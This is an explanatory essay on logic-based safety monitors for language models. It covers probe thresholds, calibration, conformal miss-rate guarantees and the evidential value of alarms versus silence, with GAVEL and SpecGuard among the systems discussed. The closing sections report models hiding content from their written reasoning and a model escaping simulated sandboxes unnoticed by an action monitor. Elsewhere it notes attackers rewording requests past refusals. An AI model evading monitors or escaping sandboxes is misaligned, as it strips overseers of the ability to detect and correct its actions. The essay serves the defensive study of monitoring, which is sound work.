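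## Setting the thresholds

Raising a probe's threshold reduces its false positives but increases its misses. In a rule check, an operator can set thresholds on the probe scores before the logic runs (atom thresholds), on the combined score afterwards (a violation threshold), or on both.

GAVEL's main results use 23 atom thresholds and no violation threshold, while the fuzzy body-part monitors use only a violation threshold. "Threat" appears in three of GAVEL's rules, so an operator who lowers its threshold to catch more tax scams also affects the rules for racist and anti-LGBTQ content. A violation threshold affects only one rule, but it can't adjust one probe separately from the others in that rule. If threat scores are too low and the operator lowers the violation threshold for "threat AND taxation" to compensate, weaker taxation scores will pass as well.

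### Calibrated scores and cut-offs

Suppose a threat probe is poorly calibrated, and only 60% of the texts it scores at 0.90 contain a threat. Platt scaling can correct this by fitting a sigmoid curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies, so that 0.90 becomes 0.60. The texts stay in the same order, so the probe is no better at telling threats from other texts. A cut-off of 0.60 now selects exactly the texts that a cut-off of 0.90 selected before.

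Calibration does make it possible to calculate a cut-off. If a text contains a threat with probability p, raising an alarm is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the operator should raise an alarm whenever p is above 0.02. With uncalibrated scores, the operator has to find the matching cut-off by trying candidates on labelled data.

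Calibrating the atoms of a rule can also change which conversations score highest. Suppose one conversation scores 0.90 for threat and 0.70 for taxation, and another scores 0.80 for both. The Gödel AND takes the lower of the two scores, so the second conversation ranks higher, with 0.80 to the first's 0.70. If calibration lowers their threat scores to 0.60 and 0.50, the first ranks higher, with 0.60 to the second's 0.50.

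Schwalbe and colleagues calibrated their body-part probes by averaging each score over many plausible sets of probe weights, which makes scores less extreme where the training data leave the weights uncertain. Calibration raised the AUC for whole images only slightly, by 0.005 to 0.007 on EfficientDet, depending on the logic, and by at most 0.001 on Mask R-CNN. At a threshold of 0.5 on EfficientDet, the F1 score rose from 0.557 to 0.592 with Łukasiewicz logic but fell from 0.421 to 0.411 with two-valued logic.

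The probes needed little correction because training with cross-entropy had already left them fairly well calibrated. On Mask R-CNN, the largest gap between score and frequency, averaged over the five probes, fell from 0.146 to 0.140. The detectors' own person scores, which the rule also uses, were left unchanged.

When a concept is rare, the average calibration error can be low even if some scores are badly calibrated. For probes trained with another penalty, the Dice loss, calibration reduced the average error from 0.010 to 0.001, but the largest gap was still 0.451. Most pixels are background with scores near 0, so they probably dominate the average, whereas alarms depend on high scores.

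Choosing a good cut-off mattered more. Schwalbe and colleagues found that the best violation threshold was consistently away from 0.5, and this would be so even for perfectly calibrated scores. F1 equals

2 × correct alarms / (alarms + real cases).

An extra alarm on an image that is faulty with probability p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best cut-off is half the best F1. If violation scores were calibrated probabilities, the cut-off would be about 0.23 for Mask R-CNN, whose best F1 was 0.466, and 0.38 for EfficientDet, whose best was 0.755. But the violation score is the highest window average in an image, not the probability that the image is faulty, so an operator needs labelled images to find the best cut-off.

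### Rare violations

Schwalbe and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, "a person should have a body part". It looks for false detections, where the detector draws a person box around something else. If no body-part probe fires inside a box, the rule is broken. They counted a box as a false detection if its confidence was above 0.5 and the true person boxes covered less than 20% of it. The ranges in the table cover three logics with calibrated probes, and the last row is calculated from the first:

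| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false detections | 1.60% | 0.03% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.23 to 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| F1 if every box triggers an alarm | 0.03 | 0.0006 |

Unlike AUC, F1 depends on how rare false detections are, and EfficientDet has more than 3,000 other boxes for each false detection. The monitor is far better than one that always raises an alarm, but most of its alarms are still wrong. The paper's F0.1 scores imply that at most about 17% of alarms on Mask R-CNN and 12% on EfficientDet are right at any threshold that catches at least a tenth of the false detections.

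The AUC may also be inflated. A violation score can't exceed the confidence of its box, and every false detection has a confidence above 0.5 by definition. If the comparison included many low-confidence boxes, they got low scores regardless of what the body-part probes output.

Language model monitors may face even rarer violations. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks a rule, a monitor that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations will raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million conversations, so about one alarm in 106 will be true.

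For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm. GAVEL generated 500 dialogues for each category. A monitor that raised no false alarms on that many harmless dialogues could still have a false alarm rate as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate one alarm in 64 would be true.

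### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Choosing the threshold with the best F1 on labelled data does not guarantee any level of performance on new data. Kapoor and colleagues compare this method with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to guarantee an error rate without assuming a particular shape for the score distribution.

Their robot monitor uses Embedding Temporal Logic, in which the atoms are distances instead of probe scores. An engineer supplies a reference image of the concept, such as the view from a goal. A pretrained vision network turns this image into a list of numbers, z_g, called an embedding, and does the same for each camera frame, giving z_t. The atom is true when the distance between the two is at most a threshold ε:

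d(z_t, z_g) ≤ ε.

The engineer doesn't have to train a probe, but does need labelled runs to choose ε. The conformal method has three steps:

1. Collect n labelled runs that played no part in training and that each contain the concept in at least one frame.
2. In each run, find the largest distance among the frames that contain the concept. Any threshold below this distance would miss at least one of them.
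3. Sort these n distances and use the k-th smallest as ε, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here α is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 40 runs and α = 0.10, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 36.9, which rounds up to k = 37. The threshold is the 37th smallest distance, which is large enough to catch every relevant frame in at least 37 of the 40 runs.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the atom is true on every frame of a new run that contains the concept. Sorting the new run's largest distance together with the other 40 gives a list of 41. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the old ones, its distance is equally likely to take any place in that list, so the chance that it is among the lowest 37 is 37/41, or 90.2%.

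The method needs at least 9 runs for a 10% miss rate, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer runs, k is larger than n, and the only safe threshold makes the atom true on every frame.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, using 40 runs for calibration and 60 for testing, with α = 0.10. For the atom "the car is at the goal", switching from the best-F1 threshold to the conformal one raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. These figures are per frame, but the guarantee applies to whole runs, so the 0.93 doesn't test it directly. A conformal threshold limits misses to the chosen rate, so it can allow more misses than the best-F1 threshold does. For "the car is near the obstacle", recall fell from 0.94 to 0.92 because the best-F1 threshold already marked the atom true more readily.

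For a probe, the calculation runs in reverse because a high score means the concept is present. An operator could take the highest threat score from each of 50 labelled threat conversations and, for a 5% miss rate, set the threshold at the second-lowest of these scores.

The same method can limit false alarms if it uses harmless examples instead. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models that classify emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and recall fell from 0.938 to 0.875. If 2% of emails were malicious, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 32% to 69%. If only one in 10,000 were malicious, that share would be about 1% even with the lower false positive rate. The language models' scores took only 10 or 11 different values, and recalibrating them by two standard methods worked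 no differently from applying a cut-off to the raw scores.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires the scores of the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. Scores are exchangeable if the runs are independent draws from the same source. A threat probe's scores stop being exchangeable when users switch to another language, when the company updates the model, or when scammers learn which phrasing keeps the scores low. They also aren't exchangeable if engineers use the same conversations to choose the probe's layer and to calibrate its threshold, since the probe may then do better on those conversations than on new ones.

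Tokens from one conversation resemble each other, so 50,000 tokens from 50 conversations don't count as 50,000 independent examples. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem by taking one distance from each run.

Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over the calibration sets that an operator might collect. With 40 runs, there is a 13% chance of drawing a set whose threshold catches fewer than 85% of new runs completely. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this guarantee with a stronger one, which keeps the error rate within its limit for all but a small share of calibration sets. The stronger guarantee needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data. To be 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 10%, the operator in the example would have to use the 39th smallest distance instead of the 37th, and the minimum number of runs would rise from 9 to 22.

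*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* shows how much a change of domain can matter. The researchers took each of their 20 domain probes, with a threshold fitted in the same domain, and applied it in every other domain. The probes still ranked cases well, with an average AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.952 in their own domains. Calibration and thresholds transferred less well:

| Measure | Same domain | Other domains, typical | Other domains, 95th percentile |
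|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, threshold set for 5% | 5% | 7% (median) | 26% to 31% |
| False positive rate at 95% detection | 27.7% | 34.7% (mean) | 77% to 94% |
| Average calibration error after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 (mean) | 0.40 |

The paper's main text cites the 77% to 94% range as the result of moving a fixed threshold to another domain. That range describes the worst cases, and the average increase is only seven percentage points. But an operator without labelled data from the new domain can't tell whether their case is typical or one of the worst.

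Choosing a new threshold requires far less data than training a new detector. The researchers gave several detectors ten labelled pairs from each domain, and then all the calibration data available. The resulting F1 scores were:

| Detector | Original threshold | Ten pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
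| Llama Guard 3 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| Language model as judge | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| The paper's own probe | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 |

The first four are text classifiers built for general safety, and their original thresholds rarely flag regulatory violations. The new thresholds helped them considerably. However, half the cases in this dataset are violations, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier remain below that even with all the data. Resetting the thresholds with only ten pairs made the results worse for the judge and the probe, which already had suitable thresholds.

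*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for activation monitors. The evaluators first define what counts as one alarm, then fix the threshold at a stated level of confidence, and finally test the unchanged monitor under new conditions. They also compare it with a monitor that uses only information available without activations. Testing under new conditions can reveal that a threshold doesn't transfer, but only for the changes the evaluators thought to include.

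### From atoms to whole rules

The theorem of Kapoor and colleagues covers a single atom. They also tested "at the goal AND NOT near the obstacle", but its figures are identical to those for "at the goal" alone. The two zones don't overlap, so a car at the goal always meets the second condition.

Suppose a rule forbids "threat AND taxation AND posing as human", and the operator calibrates each probe to miss its concept in at most 5% of the conversations that break the rule. By the sum bound, the monitor then misses at most 15% of violations, so it is guaranteed to catch only 85%. Guaranteeing 95% would require a miss rate of at most 1.67% for each probe, and calibrating to that rate takes at least 59 labelled conversations instead of 19.

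This calculation also assumes that the operator calibrated the probes on conversations that break the rule. If the operator instead calibrated the threat probe once on threats of all kinds and reused its threshold in every rule, which would be more convenient, the probe could miss more than 5% of the threats in tax scams even if it missed at most 5% of all threats.

Negated atoms need the opposite guarantee, because NOT swaps the effects of a probe's false positives and false negatives. In "threat AND taxation AND NOT fiction", the operator has to limit the fiction probe's false positives by calibrating it on scams that aren't fiction. A threshold low enough to catch nearly all fiction would exempt too many real scams. If another rule uses "fiction" without the NOT, the probe may need a second threshold.

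The robot monitor has the same complication. The rule "the car eventually reaches the goal" is broken when the goal atom stays false. Loosening the threshold so that this atom is marked true more easily makes the monitor more likely to count the goal as reached when it wasn't, and so to miss a failure. In the earlier grasping example, raising the threshold from 0.409 to 0.43 would have improved the recall of the "not grasped" atom but suppressed the correct alarm.

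An operator can avoid these complications by calibrating the whole rule. The operator collects labelled violations, computes the violation score of each, and sets the violation threshold with the conformal formula. The guarantee then covers the whole rule, whatever its connectives and however the probes' errors are related. With 19 violations, the operator can limit the miss rate to 5% on average. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 5%, the operator needs at least 59.

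Every new rule needs its own labelled violations, which gives up part of the benefit of editable rules. At 59 violations per rule, a collection of 100 rules would need 5,900. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks a given rule, finding 59 violations by random sampling would mean reading about 590,000 conversations. The guarantee wouldn't apply if operators had a language model write the violations instead, because those are not exchangeable with real ones. Some edits take less work. After adding "AND NOT fiction", an operator can remove the fictional cases from the existing set and recompute the scores of the rest.

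The false-alarm rate is easier to calibrate for a whole rule, because harmless conversations are plentiful. When violations are as rare as one in 10,000, an operator can even use unlabelled traffic, since the few violations hardly affect the threshold.

GAVEL's method falls between calibrating atoms and calibrating rules. Rozenfeld and colleagues added 20 checked dialogues for each concept to the 50 misuse dialogues reserved in each category, and they chose the atom thresholds by comparing true and false positive rates. They don't guarantee a particular miss rate, and 20 dialogues could not support a strong guarantee. The lowest miss rate the conformal method can guarantee from 20 examples is 1/21, or 4.8%, which adds up to 14% for a rule that requires three concepts.

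The 50 misuse dialogues per category would have been enough to calibrate each of the nine rules as a whole at a 5% miss rate. They were instead used to set atom thresholds, which new rules would reuse. "Creating content" appears in four of the nine rules, so its threshold partly reflects what worked for phishing, election propaganda and two kinds of hateful content. A new rule about fake product reviews would start with that threshold, and the rule's miss rate would be unknown without labelled examples of fake reviews.

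Because GPT-4.1 wrote all the misuse dialogues, the calibration and test sets may well be exchangeable with each other, but probably not with real conversations. An operator could raise the thresholds, using only harmless conversations, until the false positive rate on real traffic was acceptable, but would then have to remeasure how many scams the monitor catches.

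## What an overseer can do with an alarm, and with silence

A novelist asks a chatbot for a letter in which a crooked tax inspector threatens a widow with prison unless she pays by Friday, and the chatbot writes it. Both probes correctly detect their concepts, so the AND is true and the letter breaks the tax-scam rule, even though nobody is in danger.

The "AND NOT fiction" exemption would clear the novelist. But a scammer can ask for the same letter and claim to be writing the same novel, and the two conversations may then match word for word. No probe, rule or human reader could tell them apart, because they differ only in whether someone later sends the letter to a real widow.

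A broad definition makes harmless matches more common. GAVEL's definition of a threat includes intimidation through legal or tax consequences, and an accountant's chatbot that correctly warns a client about penalties and court action comes close to meeting that definition.

Harm can also occur without breaking a rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect attackers to struggle to avoid the concepts in a rule, because doing so undermines the attack. That is plausible for a scam that works through fear, but the scammer can switch to a fake refund. And none of GAVEL's 23 concepts concerns medicine, so a reply that recommends a lethal drug dose would break none of the nine rules. (The authors did not aim for full coverage and leave further rules to a community of users.)

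### What the election rule flags

GAVEL's rule against election propaganda is "creating content AND electoral politics". The first concept means producing structured content such as posts, articles or reports. The second covers any presence of elections, parties, candidates, campaigns or partisan views. Applied as written, the rule gives these results:

| What the model writes | Breaks the rule | Harmful |
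|---|---|---|
| A pupil's essay on how women won the vote | yes | no |
| A candidate's own campaign leaflet | yes | no |
| A hundred posts falsely reporting that a candidate has died | yes | yes |
| A chat reply that gives a voter the wrong polling day | probably not | yes |

Suppose 80% of this rule's alarms are correct and 2% of the texts that break it are deceptive. Then about 1.6% of alarms come from deceptive texts, ignoring any deception among the false alarms. Perfect probes would raise that only to 2%.

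A narrower rule would help more. The operator could add "AND (conspiratorial OR posing as human)", using concepts GAVEL already has. The rule should then stop flagging the essay and most leaflets, but it might also miss a sober, official-looking notice that names the wrong polling station.

The broad rule is fine as it stands for a bank that wants its customer-service chatbot to stay out of politics altogether, because every match breaches the bank's policy, whether or not it harms anyone. Rozenfeld and colleagues designed GAVEL for company policies as well as safety, and the fourth premise is much easier to satisfy for a policy like this.

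### Are fixed rules too rigid?

Rozenfeld and colleagues defend Boolean rules against the objection that they are too restrictive for abstract behaviour. They argue that safety-critical settings need exact, auditable definitions of a violation. People who disagree with a definition can edit it or choose another, and GAVEL can run alongside other safeguards.

The reply is convincing about the formula. Anyone who reads the one-line election rule can see that it has no atom for deception, and can object before an operator deploys it. Finding the same gap in a trained classifier would take a lot of testing. But an auditor still has to test what each atom's probe responds to.

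Choosing how broad a rule should be is still difficult when the rule can be edited. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a monitor that reads text. Loose rules flag any conversation that combines a risky topic with a request for action, while tight ones catch only a few fixed phrasings.

Having a language model write the rules, as GAVEL's companion tool does, adds another source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. GAVEL's formulas are much simpler, so its tool may well do better, but a person should still read every generated rule.

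### What a log of fired atoms proves

When a GAVEL rule fires, the operator can see the formula and the tokens that triggered it. SpecGuard attaches a "witness" to each alarm: the rule, the turns involved, the atoms that were true, the text behind each atom, and a digital fingerprint of the record. A checker can replay the witness and confirm the verdict.

Li and colleagues tested this on 5,000 randomly generated sequences of atoms. The monitor raised an alarm on 995 of them, and all 1,652 witnesses replayed correctly. The sequences contained no language, so the test covers only the logic. Li and colleagues state that their formal guarantees begin once the atoms have values and do not assume that the monitor read the text correctly.

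An overseer can use a log to prove which rule fired, which readings triggered it, and that nobody altered the record afterwards. This is useful in a dispute about whether an operator followed its own procedure.

Someone still has to check the atoms to establish that the model made a threat. With SpecGuard, a reviewer can read the words that triggered each atom. If a probe triggered it, the reviewer can read the text around the token, which works if the threat is visible there. But the main reason for using activations is to detect what the text doesn't show, and reading the text can't confirm those detections.

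An operator could save the activations and test them later with a second probe. GAVEL reads 14 layers of 4,096 numbers each from Mistral-7B, or about 115 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so a 1,000-token conversation would need about 115 megabytes. Keeping the text and the exact version of the model, and recomputing the activations when a case is disputed, would take less storage.

### Matching the response to the evidence

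The earlier monitor for rare violations raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million conversations. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, but that is enough to justify some responses to an alarm.

Logging needs the least evidence. A false entry costs some storage and some of the user's privacy.

Reading every alarm at three minutes each would take about 505 hours per million conversations. Reading a random sample of 200 takes ten hours and should turn up about two real violations, which gives the operator a rough estimate of the share of alarms that are correct. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first would probably find more violations, but it wouldn't give a fair estimate of that share.

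The next option is to pass every alarm to a slower checker, such as a language model that reads the conversation. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the confirmed alarms are true.

This calculation assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the probes' errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, gives some support for using two different kinds of monitor. It found that the errors of a probe and a separate text classifier are more independent of each other than the errors of two text classifiers.

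But a checker that must confirm every alarm limits what the system can catch. In GAVEL's misdirection test, where harmless chatter surrounded the misuse, GPT-4 caught only 23% of cases. A system with GPT-4 as its second stage could have caught no more than that, however good its probes were.

Kramár and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using two thresholds on one probe score. Below the lower threshold the system does nothing, above the upper one it acts on the probe alone, and only the cases in between go to a language model. When 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than for the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide.

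An overseer needs stronger evidence to refuse to answer, because a false alarm then affects a user. Anthropic set the monitors in this comparison to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its earlier text-only system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. GAVEL had a false positive rate of 8.8% on UltraChat. The conversations and rules were different, but that rate is so much higher that refusing on every GAVEL alarm looks impractical. A refusal also shows an attacker that something triggered the monitor, so they can keep rewording the request until it gets through.

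Stopping a model mid-task requires the most evidence. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) might have cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one. Even correct interventions can leave the task unfinished. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give most of their main claims, including single-study results like this one, their lowest certainty rating.

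Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) got better results in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* by intervening earlier. Their monitor estimates the risk of a future violation, partly by sampling ways the run might continue, and then changes the agent's input or replaces its output. This significantly reduced violations while largely preserving the agents' task performance.

If an operator instead alters the activations, the next threat score may be low even if the model is still making the threat, because the probe reads those same activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection, so GAVEL's results don't show how well any of these responses work.

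### Why silence supports less

When the monitor raises an alarm, a person can read the one conversation it concerns. The monitor is silent on all the others, and to treat that silence as evidence of safety, an overseer has to know how often the monitor misses rule violations and how much harm occurs without breaking any rule.

The effect on the odds of harm is

- after an alarm: odds before × (share of harmful cases flagged / share of harmless cases flagged), and
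- after silence: odds before × (share of harmful cases missed / share of harmless cases not flagged).

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a tax scam and the monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95% of scams if they all contain a threat, but only 47.5% if half of them offer refunds instead.

| | Every scam contains a threat | Half the scams contain a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a scam before monitoring | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
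| After an alarm | 1 in 106 | 1 in 212 |
| After silence | 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 19,000 |

The gap in the rule halves the value of an alarm as evidence of a scam. Silence loses far more of its value, because it now makes a scam only about half as likely, rather than about 20 times less likely.

The operator may never notice that the rule misses refund scams, because unflagged conversations are much harder to check than flagged ones. A reviewer would have to read about 19,000 unflagged conversations to find one scam on average. Reading 200 and finding none shows only that scams probably make up less than 1.5% of unflagged conversations, which was already clear. Victims' complaints are more useful because they can reveal scams that no rule describes. Staged scams also help, but only with the kinds that testers think of.

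The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied models that cheat in tests. It checked its monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Silence from SpecGuard means only that the conversation so far has not matched any of the forbidden patterns in its list.

### Rules over text and recorded actions

SpecGuard doesn't read activations. It has 15 atoms, such as "the user states a harmful aim" and "the reply gives procedural detail". Fixed text patterns determine their values: 52 that look for evidence in the wording and six that look for relations between pieces of evidence. There are ten rules, four about a single exchange and six about two consecutive ones. One of them is broken when

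- the user pursues a harmful aim in one exchange,
- asks the model to continue in the next, and
- gets a reply with substantive, specific help and no effective refusal.

GAVEL can't express this rule because it records which concepts have appeared but not their order. SpecGuard never raises an alarm on a harmful request alone, since every rule requires that the model give some help.

Li and colleagues compared it with four guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text:

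| Benchmark | SpecGuard recall | SpecGuard false positive rate | SpecGuard F1 | Best guard model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.984 | 0.028 | 0.981 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.969 | 0.107 | 0.942 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | 0.907 | 0.036 | 0.939 | 0.717 |

SpecGuard's four single-exchange rules alone reach F1 scores of 0.975, 0.899 and 0.877. So although the guard models judged each exchange separately, which seems like a serious handicap against attacks spread over several turns, most of SpecGuard's lead comes from something else, presumably its text patterns. It isn't clear how well those patterns would work on conversations outside the benchmarks. None of the four competitors was a simple word-count classifier, though such classifiers did very well on several of the safety benchmarks discussed earlier. SafeMTData counts every complete attack as positive,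 even if the model refuses at the end, so a correct alarm there doesn't necessarily mean that the model did any harm.

Alamdari and colleagues have a language model read the atoms and use temporal logic to combine them. For example, one rule is "if a valid invoice is received, it must eventually be paid". When a valid invoice arrives, the monitor adds the obligation "eventually paid" and keeps it until payment, however long that takes. Language models that judged whole records became less accurate as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. When the logic was handled separately, even small models that only labelled events matched or beat the strongest models acting as judges. Alamdari and colleagues prove their method sound under certain conditions, but a labelling mistake can still produce a wrong verdict, as a probe error can.

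A third system, *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), trains a small recurrent network to predict whether an agent's run will fail, based on the steps recorded so far, including tool calls and their responses. With the threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, it warned of 56.1% to 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The network sorts steps into unnamed learned categories, so people can't write policies over them directly. *PrefixGuard* instead combines a small state diagram built from these categories with monitors for five written rules about retail customer service.

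Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one of those rules, and the researchers confirmed the violations in the original records. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a good outcome that the agent kept the rules, or from a broken rule that the outcome was bad.

All three systems can monitor a model without access to its activations, which most companies that rent a model don't have. Their rules also don't need new probes for every model. Recorded actions are also easy to check, since a refund request is either in the log or it isn't, whereas identifying a threat requires interpretation. But these monitors can't detect anything that leaves no trace in the text or the log. An operator with access to activations could combine recorded actions with probed concepts, for example in a rule against requesting a payment after making a threat.

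### Probes in production

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed this deployment, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and monitor only what users send. In choosing thresholds, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also found that probes trained from different random starting points varied a lot, and they used this variation to select better ones. It also fits the earlier explanation of GAVEL's inconsistent false positive rates.

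Low cost is a large part of the appeal of probes. The best probes from Kramár and colleagues performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Anthropic's earlier text classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and concludes that such probes could serve as the first stage of a larger system. Neither group's probes solve the problem of determined attackers, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

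In both systems, each probe gives one score for a broad kind of misuse, and the only explicit rule is what to do at each score. Neither system uses a written formula to combine named concepts. This is probably sensible for a company with one important category of misuse and plenty of examples of it. Written rules are more useful to an operator with dozens of policies that change often, but there is no comparable account of a system that uses them in production.

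### Why interest in internal signals is growing

Many monitors of AI agents read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that this works better than looking at actions alone. Reading the reasoning depends on the model writing down the parts that matter.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong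 competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

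These results are a reason to be cautious about rule checks over text and actions, and to look at activations. A model has to compute its next step whether or not it writes down a reason, so its activations may contain some trace of the reason that a probe could find. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes methods that read a model's internals as a promising but not yet mature backstop. AISI judged in December that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

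Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues provide some evidence that probes can add information. On nine tasks analysing a model's reasoning, probes often outperformed language models that read the text when tested on unfamiliar data. But simple word-frequency classifiers often outperformed those language models too, so some of the probes' advantage may come from training on the task rather than from access to activations.

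Unwritten reasoning also makes it harder to train and test the probes. An engineer can label a written threat by reading it, but has to infer an unwritten plan from what the model does later, or create one by giving the model a secret instruction. GAVEL's training and test texts express the concepts in words, so its results don't show whether a probe for "avoiding detection", trained in the same way, would fire on an agent that planned its escape without writing about it.
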